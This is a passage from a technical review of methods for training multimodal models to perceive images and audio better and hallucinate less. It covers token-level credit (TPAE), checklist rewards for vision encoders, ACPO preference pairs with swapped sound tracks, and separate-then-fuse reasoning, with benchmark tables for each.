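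TPAE learns what is normal for each token from the correct answers in a group. If "5" usually has high dependence and low uncertainty in correct answers, but both are high in a wrong one, TPAE subtracts up to 0.5 from that token's advantage. In the original 12,800 answers, 7.64 per cent of the tokens in wrong answers were more than three standard deviations from normal. Annotators examined 200 of these unusual tokens and judged 68.5 per cent to be perception errors and 18.8 per cent reasoning errors. Without the same check on ordinary tokens from wrong answers, it is hard to know how well TPAE picks out errors.

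TPAE imposes no extra penalty on a token that never appears in the correct answers, which is an important gap. For example, if every correct answer contains "chair" and a wrong one contains "bed", "bed" may get no extra penalty. TPAE still raised average accuracy from 43.9 to 47.6 per cent with GRPO and from 45.0 to 48.7 per cent with DAPO. VPPO scored 47.6 per cent on the same tests.

### Whether these rewards improve perception

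A model can get more answers right by reasoning better about what it already perceives. Cho and colleagues examined this by training different parts of the model with different rewards. In ordinary GRPO, the reward for the final answer updates the vision encoder, the adapter and the language model together. This penalizes an encoder that supplied the right information if the language model then reasons badly, and reinforces one that supplied the wrong information if the answer happens to be right.

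The method used checklists of simple questions about each diagram, such as "What length is marked on AB?" The answers were used to train only the vision encoder, while the reward for the final answer trained the adapter and the language model. The table compares ways of training the encoder in the 3-billion-parameter model.

| What trained the vision encoder | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
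|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer (GRPO) | 35.20% |
| Nothing (frozen encoder) | 35.87% |
| Both rewards | 36.13% |
| Checklist reward only | 37.21% |

Leaving the encoder unchanged worked slightly better than training it on final answers. There was therefore no sign that the usual reward improved this model's encoder, and the gain over the untrained model's 33.61 per cent probably came from training the other parts. The checklist reward helped, but applying both rewards to all parts of the model lowered accuracy to 34.00 per cent.

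Cho and colleagues also measured perception directly, with 943 checklist questions about new diagrams, each answered 12 times. Their model got 62.6 per cent of the answers right, compared with 61.1 per cent for PAPO, another method that compares predictions with and without a degraded image. Their reward was aimed specifically at perception, yet it gained only 1.5 points over PAPO on simple questions about what the diagram shows. Scores on ordinary questions about photographs barely changed. On one such test, the model scored 84.10 per cent before training and 84.37 per cent after, a difference of three questions.

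All the experiments with token-level credit above use still images, most of their questions are about mathematics, and none tests dialogue. In the original ten-word answer about the towels, GRPO would already give the two grounded words 20 per cent of the credit, so redistributing it might help less. The reward is a bigger difficulty, because a program can check that an angle is 41 degrees more easily than it can check a sentence about towels. Rubric training on OmniVChat's dialogues greatly reduced hallucination even though it scored whole replies, which suggests that what the reward checks may matter more than how training divides it among the words.

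### Preference pairs with the wrong sound track

Preference training compares two cases directly, without a numerical reward. Baid and colleagues used it in ACPO (Audio-Contrastive Preference Optimization) to stop models from inferring sounds from the picture. They took 5,000 video clips with captions and had GPT-5 split each caption into what a viewer could see and what a listener could hear. They also gave clips the sound tracks of other clips. From these they made two kinds of pair:

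- **Attribution pairs** ask the model to describe what it hears in a clip with a replaced sound track. The preferred answer describes the new sound, and the rejected one describes the picture.
- **Sensitivity pairs** use one caption of both picture and sound. Training makes the caption more likely with the clip's own sound track than with a replacement.

ACPO uses the loss from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. Let y be an answer and c the recording and instruction, with + for the preferred case and − for the rejected one. The loss is

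$$-\log \sigma\!\left(0.1\left[\log\frac{P(y^+ \mid c^+)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid c^+)} - \log\frac{P(y^- \mid c^-)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid c^-)}\right]\right)$$

where P_ref is the frozen copy's probability and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, the model and its copy agree, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the bracket to 10, the loss falls to 0.31.

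The rejected answer in an attribution pair only describes the picture, so it doesn't necessarily contain a false sound. The sensitivity pairs provide examples that do. Suppose a clip shows a police car with its siren on, the caption mentions both, and birdsong replaces the original sound track. The loss then discourages the word "siren" when only the picture suggests it.

Sensitivity pairs also concentrate training on the words that depend on the recording, without scoring each word separately. Both sides of a pair have the same caption, so the bracket is a sum of word-by-word differences. "Police car" is about equally likely with either sound track, so its two corrections largely cancel. The correction to "siren" remains, at least if the model's prediction depends on the sound. Each word in effect contributes a signed dependence score, measured with a replaced sound track instead of a missing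 one, minus the frozen copy's score.

### What ACPO gains and costs

OmniDPO, an earlier method, adds noise to the sound or picture and trains the model to favour an answer more when it comes with the clean recording than with the noisy one. Baid and colleagues object that a noisy recording still broadly matches the scene. If noise is added to a siren, for example, the siren is still there and the police car in the picture still suggests one, so the picture and sound don't conflict. They still used OmniDPO's pairs for 40 per cent of their training mixture, and new pairs with swapped sound tracks for the other 60. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of adding swapped sound tracks, not of replacing the noisy recordings with them.

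The table gives the accuracy of VideoLLaMA2 after each kind of training. Baid and colleagues ran OmniDPO themselves on this model.

| Training | AVHBench, sound | AVHBench, picture | CMM, misleading picture | CMM, misleading sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 77.2% | 73.3% | 85.0% |
| Supervised, on captions | 76.2% | 77.9% | 76.0% | 82.0% |
| OmniDPO | 78.4% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 83.3% |
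| ACPO | 79.9% | 77.7% | 81.3% | 83.5% |

The CMM result is better evidence for ACPO than the AVHBench result, because AVHBench contains mismatched clips much like those in the training pairs, while CMM's clips for this test are real. When the picture suggested an absent sound, the rate of false reports on CMM fell from 35.5 to 18.0 per cent, while correct reports of sounds that were present fell only from 82.0 to 80.5 per cent. A general bias towards "no" is unlikely to have reduced false reports so much and correct reports so little.

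Descriptions of sound also improved, with their CIDEr score rising from 27.9 to 43.6 on ordinary clips and from 13.1 to 30.6 on mismatched ones. One mismatched clip pairs video of cows on a hillside with audio of a man speaking and birds chirping. The other versions of the model described someone leading cows up a hill, while the version trained with ACPO described the speech and the birds. Part of the CIDEr gain may come from style, since ACPO's training captions and the reference captions both describe only sound.

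Baid and colleagues trained only the adapter between the audio encoder and the language model, so the better descriptions must have come from information the frozen encoder already supplied. ACPO also raised accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions by 5.6 points in video-SALMONN 2 and by 2.6 points in Qwen2.5-Omni, where training also adjusted the language model.

Accuracy fell slightly, by 1.5 points when the sound was misleading and by 1.5 points on questions about sights and sounds that usually occur together. Baid and colleagues argue that some loss is natural as a model starts to use sound, because a model that ignores sound can't be misled by it. The paper's tests cover hallucination and captions, but not ordinary question answering like that in AVSD.

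The comparison between cases seems to matter more than the swapped clips. When Baid and colleagues used ordinary supervised training on captions for the swapped clips, accuracy on sound stayed at 74.0 per cent, but accuracy on the picture fell from 77.2 to 64.3 per cent.

### Reasoning about picture and sound separately

In the separate-then-fuse method of Li and colleagues, the model first states whether to answer from the picture, the sound or both. It then writes one passage about the picture and another about the sound, combines them in a short summary, and answers. A mask blocks its attention to the sound while it writes about the picture, and to the video and the passage about the picture while it writes about the sound.

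The separation is incomplete because the mask applies only to the words the model writes, so the recording's video and sound tokens can still exchange information.

To create training labels, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-Omni answer questions with the picture alone, the sound alone and both. If the model could answer with the sound alone and with both, but not with the picture alone, they labeled the question "audio". They kept about 14,000 questions with clear labels. A first stage of GRPO rewarded the model for choosing the right label and following the format, and a second stage rewarded mainly the correct answer.

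| Test of Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | No training | GRPO with answer reward only | Separate-then-fuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVHBench, sound | 74.3% | 75.2% | 80.8% |
| AVHBench, picture | 82.0% | 81.7% | 85.1% |
| AVHBench, matching | 66.4% | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| AVQA | 89.6% | 91.3% | 92.3% |
| Valor32k-AVQA | 76.6% | 76.4% | 77.4% |
| MUSIC-AVQA | 66.0% | 66.6% | 69.9% |

Rewarding correct answers alone hardly improved accuracy on sound, whereas the full method, trained on the same questions, improved it by 6.5 points. The full method also raised accuracy on the three tests of ordinary questions in the lower half of the table. Its gain on AVQA is the least surprising, since the training questions come from that dataset. Most of that gain needed no training, as the untrained model scored 92.1 per cent with the mask and the format alone.

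The smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-7B benefited less. Its accuracy on AVHBench's picture questions rose from 70.0 to 78.6 per cent, but its accuracy on sound questions rose by less than a point, and on matching questions it fell from 61.5 to 59.5 per cent. It still improved on all three tests of ordinary questions. Supervised training lowered the larger model's accuracy on AVQA from 89.6 to 82.9 per cent and on Valor32k-AVQA from 76.6 to 68.5 per cent.

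Li and colleagues rewarded whole answers, so a correct word about the sound got the same credit as the words around it. PGPO, VPPO, PEAR and TPAE divide credit by token, but their published tests don't include video with sound. Video-KTR uses token scores to train models on video, but for reasoning questions rather than dialogue. Doing the same for audio-visual dialogue would require separate scores for picture and sound, with at least two extra runs for each answer, and a reward that checks the facts in an ordinary sentence.
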